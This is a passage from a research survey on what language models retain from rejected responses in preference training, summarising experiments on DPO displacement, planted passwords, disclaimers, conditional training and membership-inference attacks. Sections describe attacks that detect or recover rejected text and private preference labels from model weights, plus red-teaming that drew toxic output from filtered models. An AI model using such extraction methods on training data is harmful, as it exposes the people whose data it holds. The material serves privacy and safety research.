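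| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of "sure"; "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

A model's vocabulary has separate tokens for "Yes", "yes" and the same words with a space in front. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but these other forms became more likely. Someone who measured only the "Yes" token might conclude that the model had almost stopped agreeing, even though a user would see nearly the same answer.

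The displacement was harmful when the two tokens had similar meanings. As OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", various forms of "yes" gained probability, even though "yes" was in neither response.

Razin and colleagues found the same problem in safety training. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had each write two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. Another model classified each response as a refusal or not. They always preferred a refusal to an answer that complied, and used a reward model to choose when both responses were of the same type. The training aimed only to make the models refuse and did not try to preserve their helpfulness.

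DPO had the opposite effect, lowering the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on test prompts. The likely cause is that for over 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, and lowering the probability of one refusal can also lower the probability of the other.

When Razin and colleagues trained the models only on pairs with two refusals, refusal rates dropped as they had on the full dataset. These pairs contained no harmful text, so the harmful answers cannot have come from rejected responses in them. Even in the full dataset, the models had written every harmful response, so the training brought out answers they could already give. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a prior ability survived earlier alignment, but it has no bearing on whether models learn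 new content from rejected responses.

Razin and colleagues prevented the problem by choosing different pairs. They ranked the pairs by length-normalized CHES score, which measures how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses are. Training on only the 5% with the lowest scores raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Adding an imitation term to the loss also prevented the fall, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Refusal rates alone cannot show whether the model became any less able to write the harmful answers.

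### Rejected responses that remain likelier than chosen ones

DPO's loss compares changes in probability, so it can improve while the model still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measures how often this happens using ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Ranking accuracy leaves out the reference model because the trained model's own probabilities determine what it writes.

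Researchers trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2-7B with DPO on Anthropic-HH, three times each. When the loss on held-out data reached its lowest point, where developers would normally stop, the rejected response was still more likely than the preferred one in more than 90% of the pairs that the starting model had ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mainly because the model widened the gap in pairs it already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

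Corrections are rare because a pair's loss must fall very low before the ranking changes. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability of −40 and the chosen one −60. Training has to widen the gap between the two log-ratios by 20 just to make the responses equally likely. With β = 0.1, the pair's loss must fall from 0.693 to 0.127. If the initial difference is 50 instead of 20, the loss has to reach 0.0067. The weight on the pair shrinks as the loss falls, so the updates become weaker before the ranking changes.

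Some of these pairs would stay wrongly ranked even under perfect training. In the ideal solution that Chen and colleagues derive, the ratio of the two probabilities depends on α, the share of raters who prefer the chosen response:

ideal π(c|x)/π(r|x) = [π₀(c|x)/π₀(r|x)] · (α/(1 − α))^(1/β)

For the pair with a difference of 20, the chosen response ranks higher only if more than 88% of raters prefer it. But this threshold does not explain most of the errors. Chen and colleagues also tested four finished models, including Llama 2-7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT, on preference data with several raters per pair. The models' ranking accuracies were 40% to 42%, while ideal training would give median accuracies of 93% to 99%.

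Length accounts for part of the shortfall. Chosen responses tend to be longer, and every additional token lowers the probability of the whole response. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for length, the accuracies rose to 53% or 54%, only slightly better than chance.

A wrong ranking doesn't mean the model will often write the rejected response, because both responses may be extremely unlikely. A correct ranking doesn't guarantee better writing either. Early in training, ranking accuracy rose along with the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's answers. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the answers got worse. Chen and colleagues ran their training experiments on a single dataset, so the 10% figure may not hold elsewhere. Still, these results show that training a model against a response doesn't always make that response less likely than the approved alternative.

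### Separating negative updates from positive ones

A likelihood curve shows the combined effect of pushing chosen responses up and rejected responses down. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, separated the two with a method called endpoint probing. They first train a model to the end and record its answers to prompts that it did not train on. These answers are the endpoints. Then they return to earlier checkpoints and calculate whether the next update would move the model toward those answers or away from them:

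score = ∇L_end · ∇L_part

L_end is the average negative log-probability of the endpoints, and L_part is either the positive or the negative part of the training loss. If the gradients of L_end and L_part point in similar directions, the score is positive and a small update on that part makes the endpoints more likely. The scores for the two parts add up to the score for the whole loss. In a check on DPO and PPO (proximal policy optimization), the scores matched the actual one-step changes almost perfectly.

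As a baseline, Wang and colleagues applied the method to negative preference optimization, an unlearning technique that trains only on responses to avoid. The scores stayed positive throughout, so negative updates alone moved the model steadily toward particular answers, even though the training data included no examples of what to write instead.

When Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback with DPO, the result depended on the prompts. On new prompts from the same dataset, positive updates accounted for most of the model's movement toward its final answers, and negative updates had no clear effect in that direction. On prompts from Anthropic-HH, which ask for similar kinds of help but come from a different source, positive updates initially moved the model toward its final answers and negative updates moved it away. Later in training, these effects reversed. Qwen3-1.7B showed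 a similar change.

The model's answers won fewer comparisons when the researchers removed the negative updates early in training, or the positive updates later, so a negative score doesn't mean that an update is harmful. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of update restrain each other.

Reinforcement learning produced a different pattern. In PPO, updates on tokens with a positive advantage consistently moved the model toward its final answers, while updates on tokens with a negative advantage moved it away, and the two nearly canceled out. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with others to the same prompt, behaved much the same when Gemma4-E4B trained on tool use. Wang and colleagues think the negative updates help the model keep exploring alternatives. A simpler explanation that may also contribute is that on-policy training penalizes text the model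 has just written, some of which probably resembles what it will write at the end of training.

These results make it risky to treat all negative updates alike. Late in DPO, training against rejected responses helped determine how the model answered prompts from another dataset, so its effects extended beyond the rejected text. But the score only compares update directions with the final answers, which need not contain anything from the rejected responses, so it cannot be used to tell whether the model kept any of their content.

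### Other prompts

All the likelihood curves have a more basic limit because they only measure how probable a response is after one prompt, and the researchers score each token after giving the model all the earlier tokens in that response. A user can word the request differently or supply the opening words of a different text.

The change in a response's probability can vary greatly between such contexts. In the printer example, DPO lowered the insulting note's log-probability from −60 to −80 given the request to write to Dana. If a user instead asks for a scene in which two rude office workers argue about a printer, the model starts from a different hidden embedding, and the same insult might be almost as likely as before training. Held-out tests don't show whether this happens, because their prompts usually resemble the training prompts.

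Similarly, the password's probability in the note to Dana does not show how likely the model is to produce it in any other context.

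## Experiments in which content appears only as something to avoid

Researchers can test whether the content of a rejected response can surface after a different prompt by planting invented content in text that a model learns to avoid. Roger did this with passwords and found a small effect. Other experiments present text as something to avoid, but most use a loss that makes the text more likely, and their effects are much larger.

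### The password experiment

Roger trained Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, on passwords made of 16 tokens, with each token drawn at random from the same set of 26. A model that has learned this format but memorized no passwords gives each correct token a probability of 1 in 26, or 3.85%. Roger trained the model to avoid 2,560 of the passwords, and each of these negative passwords appeared 60 times in the training data. He set aside 5% of them, or 128, as held-out passwords and called the other 2,432 useful.

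Training lowered the probability of all the negative passwords when they followed the word "regular", and raised the probability of the useful ones when they followed "reverse". No held-out password followed "reverse" in training, so training never rewarded the model for writing one.

Training had three phases. In phase 1, the model learned to predict 8,192 random passwords after "regular", until it reached the 1-in-26 level. In phase 2, it trained with DPO on pairs, with a new random password as the chosen response and a negative password as the rejected one. The two differed only in their tokens, so the model had to learn something about which passwords to avoid. Roger froze half of the network during this phase.

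Phase 3 continued the DPO training and added next-token prediction on random passwords after "regular" and on the useful passwords after "reverse". The DPO loss had five times the weight of each next-token loss, so the pressure to avoid negative passwords after "regular" stayed strong.

The model could meet the new requirement in two ways. It could memorize the 2,432 useful passwords as if they were new text, which would leave the held-out ones at chance. Or it could reuse what it had stored in phase 2 and learn a general rule of producing after "reverse" whatever it avoids after "regular", which would make the held-out passwords more likely too. Roger sketches a circuit that would implement this rule, in which the prefix determines whether detecting a memorized password lowers or raises the probability of its next token.

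At their peak in phase 3, the tokens of the held-out passwords were 13% more likely than chance after "reverse" (about 4.35% instead of 3.85%). The effect was small but consistent across eight runs, each with different passwords (t-test, p < 0.0003).

Over 16 tokens, a gain of 13% per token multiplies the probability of the whole password by about seven, from about one in 44 sextillion to one in 6 sextillion, so nobody could get a held-out password from this model by asking for it. A random password of this kind holds about 75 bits of information, and the model used less than 3 of them after "reverse".

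The effect still seems to be real. Taking the peak of a fluctuating curve biases the result upward, but when Roger computed the same measure for random passwords, it came out slightly below the 1-in-26 level. Because all the passwords were random, the others gave no information about a held-out one, so anything the model learned about these 128 passwords came from text that training had only ever made less likely.

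The effect also depended on several conditions:

- The training needed the two prefixes. Without them, phase 3 would presumably have pushed the useful passwords up and down in the same context.
- Half of the network had to stay frozen in phase 2. One sentence in Roger's results names the first half, but the description of the method and a figure caption both name the second. The second half also fits the purpose of the freeze, which was to keep the passwords out of the layers nearest the output.
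- The held-out passwords had to make up less than 25% of the negative ones.
- Only some of the Pythia models showed the effect.

Even then, it was a bump in the curve during phase 3 and not a state in which the model settled.

### How far the password result carries over

The experiment shows that negative knowledge is possible, but ordinary preference training differs from Roger's setup in ways that mostly make it less likely. The two responses in an ordinary pair often differ in some general feature, such as tone in the printer pair. The model also normally sees each pair once or a few times rather than 60, and developers have no reason to freeze the second half of the network.

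Phase 3 is the strangest part, because it rewards the model for reciting most of what it has just learned to avoid. Something similar could happen by accident. Roger suggests that rejected responses might contain correct functions that appear nowhere else in the training data, in which case later training to write correct code would reward the model for using them. Or suppose a company's preference data contain a hundred real passwords in rejected notes, and the company later fine-tunes the assistant on a manual that lists ninety of them. Roger's result gives some reason to worry that the assistant could then recite the other ten.

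Roger used DPO because it memorizes passwords much faster than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He expects that a long RLHF run would give the same result, since both methods implicitly optimize the same objective. This argument is weak because the shared objective describes the ideal probabilities of outputs, and two methods can approach the same probabilities while storing different things. In RLHF, the model also has to write a password before training can penalize it. If the passwords appear only in the reward model's training data, even less information about them reaches the model. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) found that models memorized 17.6% of examples when fine-tuned on them directly and 0.9% when only the reward model had seen them.

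The effect of scale is harder to predict. A larger model can memorize text after fewer repetitions, but it may also be better at finding a general feature that makes memorizing unnecessary. Nobody seems to have published a replication or a larger version of the experiment, so the evidence for negative knowledge in the strict sense comes from one 2023 experiment on a small model.

### Penalizing names while teaching the facts around them

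The closest thing to a larger test is *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025), which used OLMo 1B, a model with a billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it on profiles of invented authors, so it could not have seen the content before. They wanted it to learn facts about these authors without learning to write their names. One version of their method leaves the names out of the loss, though they remain in the model's input. The other penalizes the names with an unlikelihood loss, which trains the model to increase log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the name's next token. Both versions use the usual next-token training for all other tokens.

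| Training | Answers containing an author's name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Names left out of the loss | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Names penalized | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The untrained model scored high on names because it copied them from the question. After training with the penalty, the model avoided the names almost completely, often by writing "she" or "he", but answered far more questions correctly than before. So it had learned which facts go with which name, although training had lowered the name's probability everywhere it appeared.

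Training rewarded the facts, so this is not quite negative knowledge. The model only had to recognize a name the user had already typed, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could supply a name from a description of the author. The unlikelihood loss also does little to make the model store a name, because its push on a token's logit is proportional to the token's probability, p, and almost vanishes for a name the model would hardly have written anyway. A DPO-style negative update pushes in proportion to 1 − p, so it stays strong for such a name.

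The experiment does show that a model can learn something from a penalized text through the text around it. In the insulting note to Dana, every token is part of the rejected response, so DPO lowers the probability of all of them. But if a rejected email appears inside a longer document that the model learns to predict, such as a training manual on workplace conduct, understanding the email helps the model predict the text that follows, so training rewards that understanding.

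The same researchers also continued OLMo 1B's pretraining on 4 billion tokens, about 5% of which came from toxic Reddit threads. Leaving the toxic sentences out of the loss, or penalizing the worst of them, improved how well a simple classifier could detect toxicity from the model's internal activations. Compared with ordinary training on the same threads, both methods improved detection more and led the model to generate much less toxic text. Non-toxic sentences from the threads did not improve detection by themselves. The method without a penalty provides clearer evidence, since the penalty method still trained the model to predict the mildly toxic sentences. Without the penalty, the gain came from reading toxic text in order to predict what followed.

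### Warnings, disclaimers and retractions

Under ordinary next-token training, a warning label is text like any other and does not penalize the content that follows it. If a file contains "do not use" followed by insecure code, training makes the model more likely to produce that code after the warning.

In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on several kinds of data about insecure code, each mixed with clean code. The models then wrote code for new tasks where a careless programmer might introduce a vulnerability, such as database queries and authentication.

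| Fine-tuning data | Insecure outputs |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7% |
| Prose about vulnerabilities, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing references, as in fiction or news | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

Every rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, so Enkhbayar probably scored about 30 outputs for each kind of data. That is enough to show that the warnings failed to prevent learning, since 23 insecure outputs out of 30 is far more than 5, but too few to show that warnings make no difference. The gap between 25 and 23 is compatible with no effect, but also with warnings that cut the rate by 25 percentage points. The apparent effect of prose descriptions, 10 outputs against 5, could easily be chance.

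The model trained on warnings included the warning in every output. Enkhbayar takes this as a sign that the model had learned a template, in which warnings come before vulnerable code, and had not understood the warning as advice. But a model that always attaches the warning has kept the link between label and code, which it would need to tell good code from bad. One of the 15 system prompts that Enkhbayar tried also suggests this. Instructions to be secure had no effect, but a statement that the model's training might be compromised reduced insecure outputs to zero, so the model could evidently still write secure code.

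Llama already wrote insecure code now and then, and fine-tuning made it do so more often, so the experiment is also about a tendency rather than new content. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested disclaimers on invented facts, using a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They fine-tuned it on 40,000 synthetic documents about a false claim, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. Every document began with a notice that the text was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version of the notice also listed the untrue parts.

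The disclaimers weakened the model's belief in claims that contradict basic science or history, such as a different law of gravity. They had little or no effect on its belief in more plausible claims, even though the model readily recognized the documents as false when asked. The test questions carried no disclaimer, so in this case the content did carry over to contexts without the label.

Slocum and colleagues prevented this in one variant by replacing the documents with chats whose system prompt described the false facts, called them false and told the model to pretend that they were true. Without that system prompt, the trained model did not believe them. They suggest that training changed a role-playing part of the model and left its ordinary beliefs unchanged. It may also matter that the system prompt stated the false facts, since a model that can read an answer in its prompt has less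 need to store it. The same instruction at the top of documents prevented belief only in the most implausible facts.

A model can also reject its own statements. Reasoning models often generate something false, correct it and go on to a correct answer. Reinforcement learning that checks only the final answer then rewards the whole text, including the mistake. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models this way on factual questions. They extracted false statements from the reasoning behind correct answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question, with the false statement as an option. They counted a statement as memorized if a later checkpoint picked it more often than the checkpoint just before the update did.

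On average, models picked these statements 4.83 percentage points more often after the update. The change was 0.17 points for the control set, which consisted of false statements the models had made about questions outside the training data. Retraction made almost no difference, with scores for retracted and unretracted statements within 0.18 points of each other in each model. The effect was generally stronger for harder questions. Atmakuru and Goyal think this may be because a rare correct answer earns a larger advantage, which would make the update affect the statements in that answer more strongly. Their main comparison uses only rewarded answers, so it doesn't show what happens to a false statement in an answer that training penalizes.

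### Conditional training

Some developers label bad text as bad and train on it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. In the method they call conditional training, a classifier scores every sentence, and the score determines whether a "good" or "bad" marker goes in front of it. The model then learns by ordinary next-token prediction. To generate text, the developers prompt the model with the "good" marker.

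Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score of a model's output to 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for an ordinary model, and left it about as capable on language tasks. The alternatives that Korbak and colleagues tried either reduced capability more or were less effective. Discarding bad documents worked well against toxicity, but models lost a good deal of capability when this method was used against personal information or badly formatted code. An unlikelihood penalty on bad sentences also reduced toxicity, but the resulting model did very poorly at predicting the last word of a passage. The penalty hardly helped against personal information.

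This training resembles Enkhbayar's, since both label bad text and then make it more likely, but the results look opposite. The difference probably arises at generation time. Korbak and colleagues supply the "good" marker, which bad text seldom followed during training. Enkhbayar's model got no such signal, so it produced the warning itself and continued as it had been trained to. Korbak and colleagues' pretraining data also contained plenty of good sentences to imitate under the "good" marker, whereas Slocum and colleagues' documents had no matching set of true statements about Roman concrete.

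Conditional training is a clear case of suppression because, by design, the model can still produce bad text. It has learned to write toxic sentences after the "bad" marker, and anyone with the weights can supply that marker. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues make this objection to control markers in general. Even with the "good" marker in place, Korbak and colleagues drew out more and more undesirable text over ten rounds of automated attacks, with no sign of a plateau.

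For the same reason, Roger does not count leaks from this kind of training as negative knowledge. If a model learned to write a password after one marker and then writes it after another, it is just not sensitive enough to the difference between the markers.

### Wrong answers in a separate head

Hamdan and Yuret, in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, keep the bad text apart from the rest of the model. Their method, Likra, trains two small add-ons, or heads, for the same pretrained model. One learns to predict correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and the other learns to predict wrong ones. To choose an answer, Likra computes a score for every option:

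score = log π₊(answer | question) − log π₋(answer | question)

Here π₊ is the probability under the head trained on correct answers, and π₋ is the probability under the head trained on wrong ones. An option scores well if it is likely under the first head but not under the second.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this beat training on correct answers alone by a wide margin.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Correct answers only | Likra |
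|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63.7% | 64.1% | 80.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |

Most of the gain came suddenly. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers, which takes only eight more training steps, added nearly 15 percentage points for Mistral-7B. Likra worked about as well when the untrained model replaced the head for correct answers.

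Plausible wrong answers, such as "salt water" for the question of which substance is a compound, helped most. Answers to other science questions helped less, as did phrases unrelated to science, such as one about playing the piano, but even the unrelated phrases brought accuracy to 70%. This suggests that part of the gain has little to do with science. Subtracting the second head's log-probability cancels some of the advantage an option gets just from being a common phrase.

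On the test questions, the head trained on correct answers raised their probability but hardly lowered that of the most tempting wrong option. The head trained on plausible wrong answers made wrong options much more likely and correct ones less likely, although it had never seen a correct answer during fine-tuning. Hamdan and Yuret argue that a few hundred wrong answers cannot have taught it the science, so the pretrained model must already have been able to tell the answers apart. Alternatively, the training could have taught the head what wrong options on this test tend to look like. Under either explanation, the model got better at recognizing wrong answers but didn't learn new facts.

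It is tempting to conclude that DPO teaches models to recognize bad responses in the same way. For a single small step, the mathematics supports this. Let g_c and g_w be the gradients of the log-probabilities of a correct and a wrong answer, and g_y that of any answer y we want to score. If one model takes a step of size η toward the correct answer and away from the wrong one,

change in log π(y) ≈ η · g_y·(g_c − g_w)

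If instead two heads start from the same weights, and the first takes a step toward the correct answer while the second takes one toward the wrong answer, the log-probability of y changes by η · g_y·g_c in the first head and by η · g_y·g_w in the second. Likra subtracts the second head's log-probability from the first's, so its score changes by the same amount.

Likra's second head ends up able to write the wrong answers, while a penalty on a single model moves their probability to other responses. Near misses are the riskiest examples for a single model because they resemble the chosen response, so penalizing them can make that response less likely too. Likra avoids this problem because its two heads share no trained weights. Its drawback is that the two heads together can rank answers but cannot easily write them.

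If Likra were trained on the printer pair, its second head would learn to write the password "tqzvbrkm". Deleting that head would remove the password completely, which is not possible when one set of weights has learned both what to write and what to avoid.

### What separates the cases

Whether training raised or lowered the probability of the text explains most of the difference between these results. Models learned unwanted text when training raised its probability, despite warnings and retractions, and disclaimers prevented this only for facts the models had strong reasons to doubt. Training that lowered the probability of random passwords left a trace in the model that took a purpose-built procedure to detect.

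Later rewards matter because they can lead a model to use content it has learned to avoid. Roger's held-out passwords rose above chance during phase 3, when training rewarded the model for reciting the others. A developer who wants to keep the printer password out of a model should therefore check more than the preference data. The same note could appear in a fine-tuning set, behind a warning label or in reasoning that ends in a correct answer, and each would make the password more likely. None of the experiments tests the most common situation, in which a large current model is trained against a response a few times and is never rewarded afterwards for using the content.

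## Tests of whether preference data can be detected in the finished model

Suppose somebody suspects that an assistant's preference data included the insulting note to Dana. If they have a copy of the note, they can check whether the model treats it differently from similar text it wasn't trained on. If they have both notes but not the labels, they can try to infer which one the model was trained against. If they have neither note, they have to get the model to write the insulting one. The first two tests can succeed even if the model can't reproduce any of the note.

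### How a low probability can give a text away

Membership inference means deciding from a model's outputs whether a particular text was in its training data. The attacker gives the text a score and guesses that it was in the data if the score passes a threshold. Most attacks use an unusually high probability as the sign of membership, because ordinary training raises the probability of the texts it includes. For a rejected response, the sign is an unusually low probability.

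Suppose the insulting note has a log-ratio of −10 under the finished model, and a close paraphrase has one of −2. Preference training made the note about 22,000 times less likely and the paraphrase about seven times less likely. If training had only made the model more polite, both should have fallen by similar amounts, so the note's extra drop of 8 in log-ratio suggests that training pushed down its particular wording.

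A single log-ratio is weak evidence that a text was in the training data, because log-ratios also vary among texts the model never trained on. If a tenth of unseen insults have log-ratios of −10 or lower, a threshold of −10 wrongly flags them as training data. Researchers therefore score many texts from inside and outside the training data and report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random training text scores higher than a random unseen one. For rejected responses, a lower log-ratio counts as a higher score. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

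### Recognizing a response or a pair

Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, turned this idea into an attack on preference data. They trained nine models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on two datasets. One contains answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and the chosen answer is the one with more votes. The other contains texts based on IMDB film reviews, and the chosen response is the positive one.

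The attack computes the ratio π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) for each response y. A high ratio suggests that y was a chosen response in the training data, and a low ratio suggests that it was a rejected one. The score for a whole pair is the chosen response's ratio minus the rejected one's. The table gives the AUROC for Mistral-7B on Stack Exchange.

| Training | Chosen | Rejected | Whole pair |
|---|---|---|---|
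| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| PPO | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| DPO | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.93 |

After DPO, a rejected answer from the training data scored higher than an unseen rejected answer 76% of the time, so the model's response to rejected text was not just a general tendency to disfavor bad answers. Older attacks, designed for ordinary training text, reached at most 63% on the same rejected answers. DPO may not account for all of the 76%, since the figure was already 61% before preference training, perhaps because the training and test answers differ in some other way.

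The 0.93 for whole pairs is the most striking number but is less informative about the rejected text, because the pair score subtracts ratios rather than their logarithms. A fall in the rejected response's log-ratio from −2 to −10 therefore changes the score by only about 0.14, which a large ratio for the chosen response can easily outweigh.

The attack worked much less well on the film reviews, with scores of 0.57, 0.61 and 0.56 for Mistral-7B after DPO. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the task being easier. Within a fifth of an epoch, the model could tell chosen from rejected reviews more than 90% of the time. This fits the argument that a model has little need to learn particular texts when a general feature separates the two responses. Positive sentiment does this for the film reviews, but no feature that simple explains votes on Stack Exchange.

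These tests compare trained responses with other people's answers to other questions, not with paraphrases, so the scores might reflect the content of a rejected answer rather than its exact words. The attack also requires probabilities from both the finished model and a reference model, which an outsider can usually get only if the weights are public. The reference model doesn't have to be an exact match. When Feng and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model as the reference for the 3-billion-parameter one, or the reverse, the scores for rejected Stack Exchange answers were still 0.67 and 0.73.

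### Why DPO leaks more than PPO

DPO trains directly on both responses in a pair, whereas preference data affect a PPO model only through the reward model's scores. The PPO model leaked less even though it had not learned less. On Stack Exchange, the reward model gave its answers an average score of −0.77, compared with −1.04 for DPO and −1.95 before preference training.

Feng and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that DPO is more likely to overfit than PPO, because DPO relies on the limited set of responses in the dataset while PPO can keep sampling new ones. They then show that overfitting makes membership easier to infer, especially with a small dataset. The argument compares upper bounds on the two methods' errors and leaves out the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so it makes the difference plausible but does not prove it.

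Differential privacy, the standard defense against membership inference, limits the influence of any one training example, usually by adding noise to the updates. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) repeats Feng and colleagues' attack on DPO models, using 1,000 pairs from the training data and 1,000 unseen ones. Differentially private fine-tuning did not protect well enough against the attack. When the model was trained instead on synthetic pairs generated under differential privacy, the attack performed close to chance, perhaps because the model never trained on the real text.

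### Private details in rejected responses

A developer could try to protect private information by training the model against revealing it. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (Yang, Liu and Li, 2026) tested this with 100 invented identifiers. The researchers made preference pairs in which the rejected response revealed an identifier and the chosen response did not. They added different amounts of these pairs to ordinary preference data and ran 100 steps of DPO on two small Gemma models. They then gave each model the start of every identifier and measured the average log-probability per token it assigned to the rest.

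A version of the 2-billion-parameter model that never saw the identifiers gave −7.3. The figure was −11.8 when the training data included half the privacy pairs, −12.6 when it included all of them, and −31.9 when it included each one twice. The last figure is far below chance, since guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 256,000 tokens would give about −12.5.

This is close to the situation Roger warned about, where an abnormally low score reveals the secret. But the identifiers would stand out only if other identifiers of the same form kept a higher probability. Yang and colleagues had no separate held-out set to check this. The half-size pool left out 17 of the 100 identifiers, which could have served as a small held-out set, but the results average over all 100.

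Their membership test compared pairs that the model happened to train on during the 100 steps with pairs from the same pool that it did not. The AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.82 for ordinary helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, but between 0.47 and 0.54, or about chance, for the privacy pairs. The model may therefore have learned to avoid identifiers in general without recording particular ones. This is weak evidence, with three runs per setting and as few as 17 pairs in a group, but it agrees with the film review results.

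### Inferring which response was rejected

Sometimes the prompt and responses are public, and only the label showing which response the annotator preferred is private. A person's choice between two answers about abortion could reveal their politics, for example, even if a model wrote both answers. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who knows the prompt and both responses and tries to infer the label. The attacker compares the finished model with the pretrained one and picks the response whose log-probability rose more, or fell less.

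The attacker will often be right even about pairs the model never saw, because the model has learned what people generally prefer. To subtract this, Jiang and colleagues define a memorization advantage:

advantage = [A(trained, seen) − A(pretrained, seen)] − [A(trained, unseen) − A(pretrained, unseen)]

A is the attack's accuracy with a given model on seen or unseen pairs. If the attack's accuracy is 55% on both sets with the pretrained model, but 75% on seen pairs and 65% on unseen pairs with the trained model, the advantage is 10 percentage points.

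The attack had an advantage of 9.8 points against ordinary DPO on Anthropic-HH, 7.4 on a set of Reddit summaries and 9.6 on UltraFeedback, so the models retained something about individual labels. It is less clear that the negative updates caused this. In the main comparison, the models were fine-tuned on the chosen responses alone before ordinary DPO. The attack measures changes from the pretrained model, so it also picks up the effect of that fine-tuning.

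Jiang and colleagues' private version exploits the form of the DPO gradient. If somebody swaps the labels of a pair, the bracket in the gradient changes sign, and the weight w = 1 − σ(βm) becomes 1 − w. For the original bracket, this means that the label decides only whether its multiplier is w or w − 1. The private method replaces that multiplier with a random one:

- w + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1)
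- w − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), otherwise

The parameter ε limits how much the training can reveal about any label. At ε = 0.5, an attacker who starts with even odds can become at most 62% sure of a label. With this setting, at the start of training, when w is 0.5, the multiplier is 2.04 with a probability of 62% and −2.04 with a probability of 38%. Its average is still w, so training moves in the right direction overall. Randomizing the multiplier reduced the memorization advantage to less than 1 point on all three datasets. Some of the reduction probably came from the initial fine-tuning, in which the private models, unlike those trained with ordinary DPO, learned to imitate both responses equally.

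This method hides only the preference label, not the text of the prompts and responses. If a developer used it on the printer pair, there would be a 38% chance that the update made the note containing "tqzvbrkm" more likely instead of less likely. Jiang and colleagues intend the method for data in which the prompts and responses are not sensitive.

*Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) considers a similar risk for groups. The attacker tries to infer the opinions of different regions from a model fine-tuned on their average answers to the World Values Survey. A successful attack would reveal what people in a region prefer, but not any rejected text.

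### What a reward model memorizes

In classic RLHF, only the reward model is trained on the rejected responses. If the printer pair were in the data, "tqzvbrkm" would be part of the reward model's input, while the language model being aligned (the policy) would receive only scores for its own answers. Tests for rejected text in this setup would therefore examine the reward model.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how much a reward model's judgment of a pair depends on having trained on it. This is counterfactual memorization:

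memorization = average p(correct), trained on the pair − average p(correct), not trained on it

Here p(correct) is the probability the reward model gives to the human's choice. A pair that averages 0.9 when included in training and 0.6 when withheld has a memorization score of 0.3, the difference between the two. To estimate these averages, Verhoeven and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter reward model on each of 25 overlapping subsets of the data, with each pair in 20 of them. They did this for two datasets, PRISM (about 58,000 pairs) and Community (about 137,000 pairs).

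High scores were rare, because the reward models judged most pairs correctly even without training on them. Verhoeven and colleagues also found that memorization was concentrated in easy pairs, where the user strongly preferred one response. It would be more useful for a reward model to learn general rules for these pairs and memorize only the exceptions. A stronger preference made the reward model more accurate on pairs it had seen in training, but hardly improved its accuracy on new ones.

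The reward models also learned shortcuts. The responses in PRISM come from 21 language models, and the strongest predictor of the reward model's behavior was which language model wrote each response. The reward model had apparently learned to recognize their styles, then memorized cases where a user preferred a response from a usually less popular model. In Community, memorization was high for a group of less educated users, almost all recruited in a second round. Verhoeven and colleagues withheld all of a user's pairs together, so a pair's score can include what the reward model learned about that user from other pairs.

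These results show that a reward model retains information about labels, writing styles and users, but not that it holds the wording of rejected responses. This kind of reward model outputs a number rather than text, so nobody can prompt it to recite those responses. Developers normally use the reward model only during training, so users of the finished assistant do not interact with it.

### Getting the model to write the text

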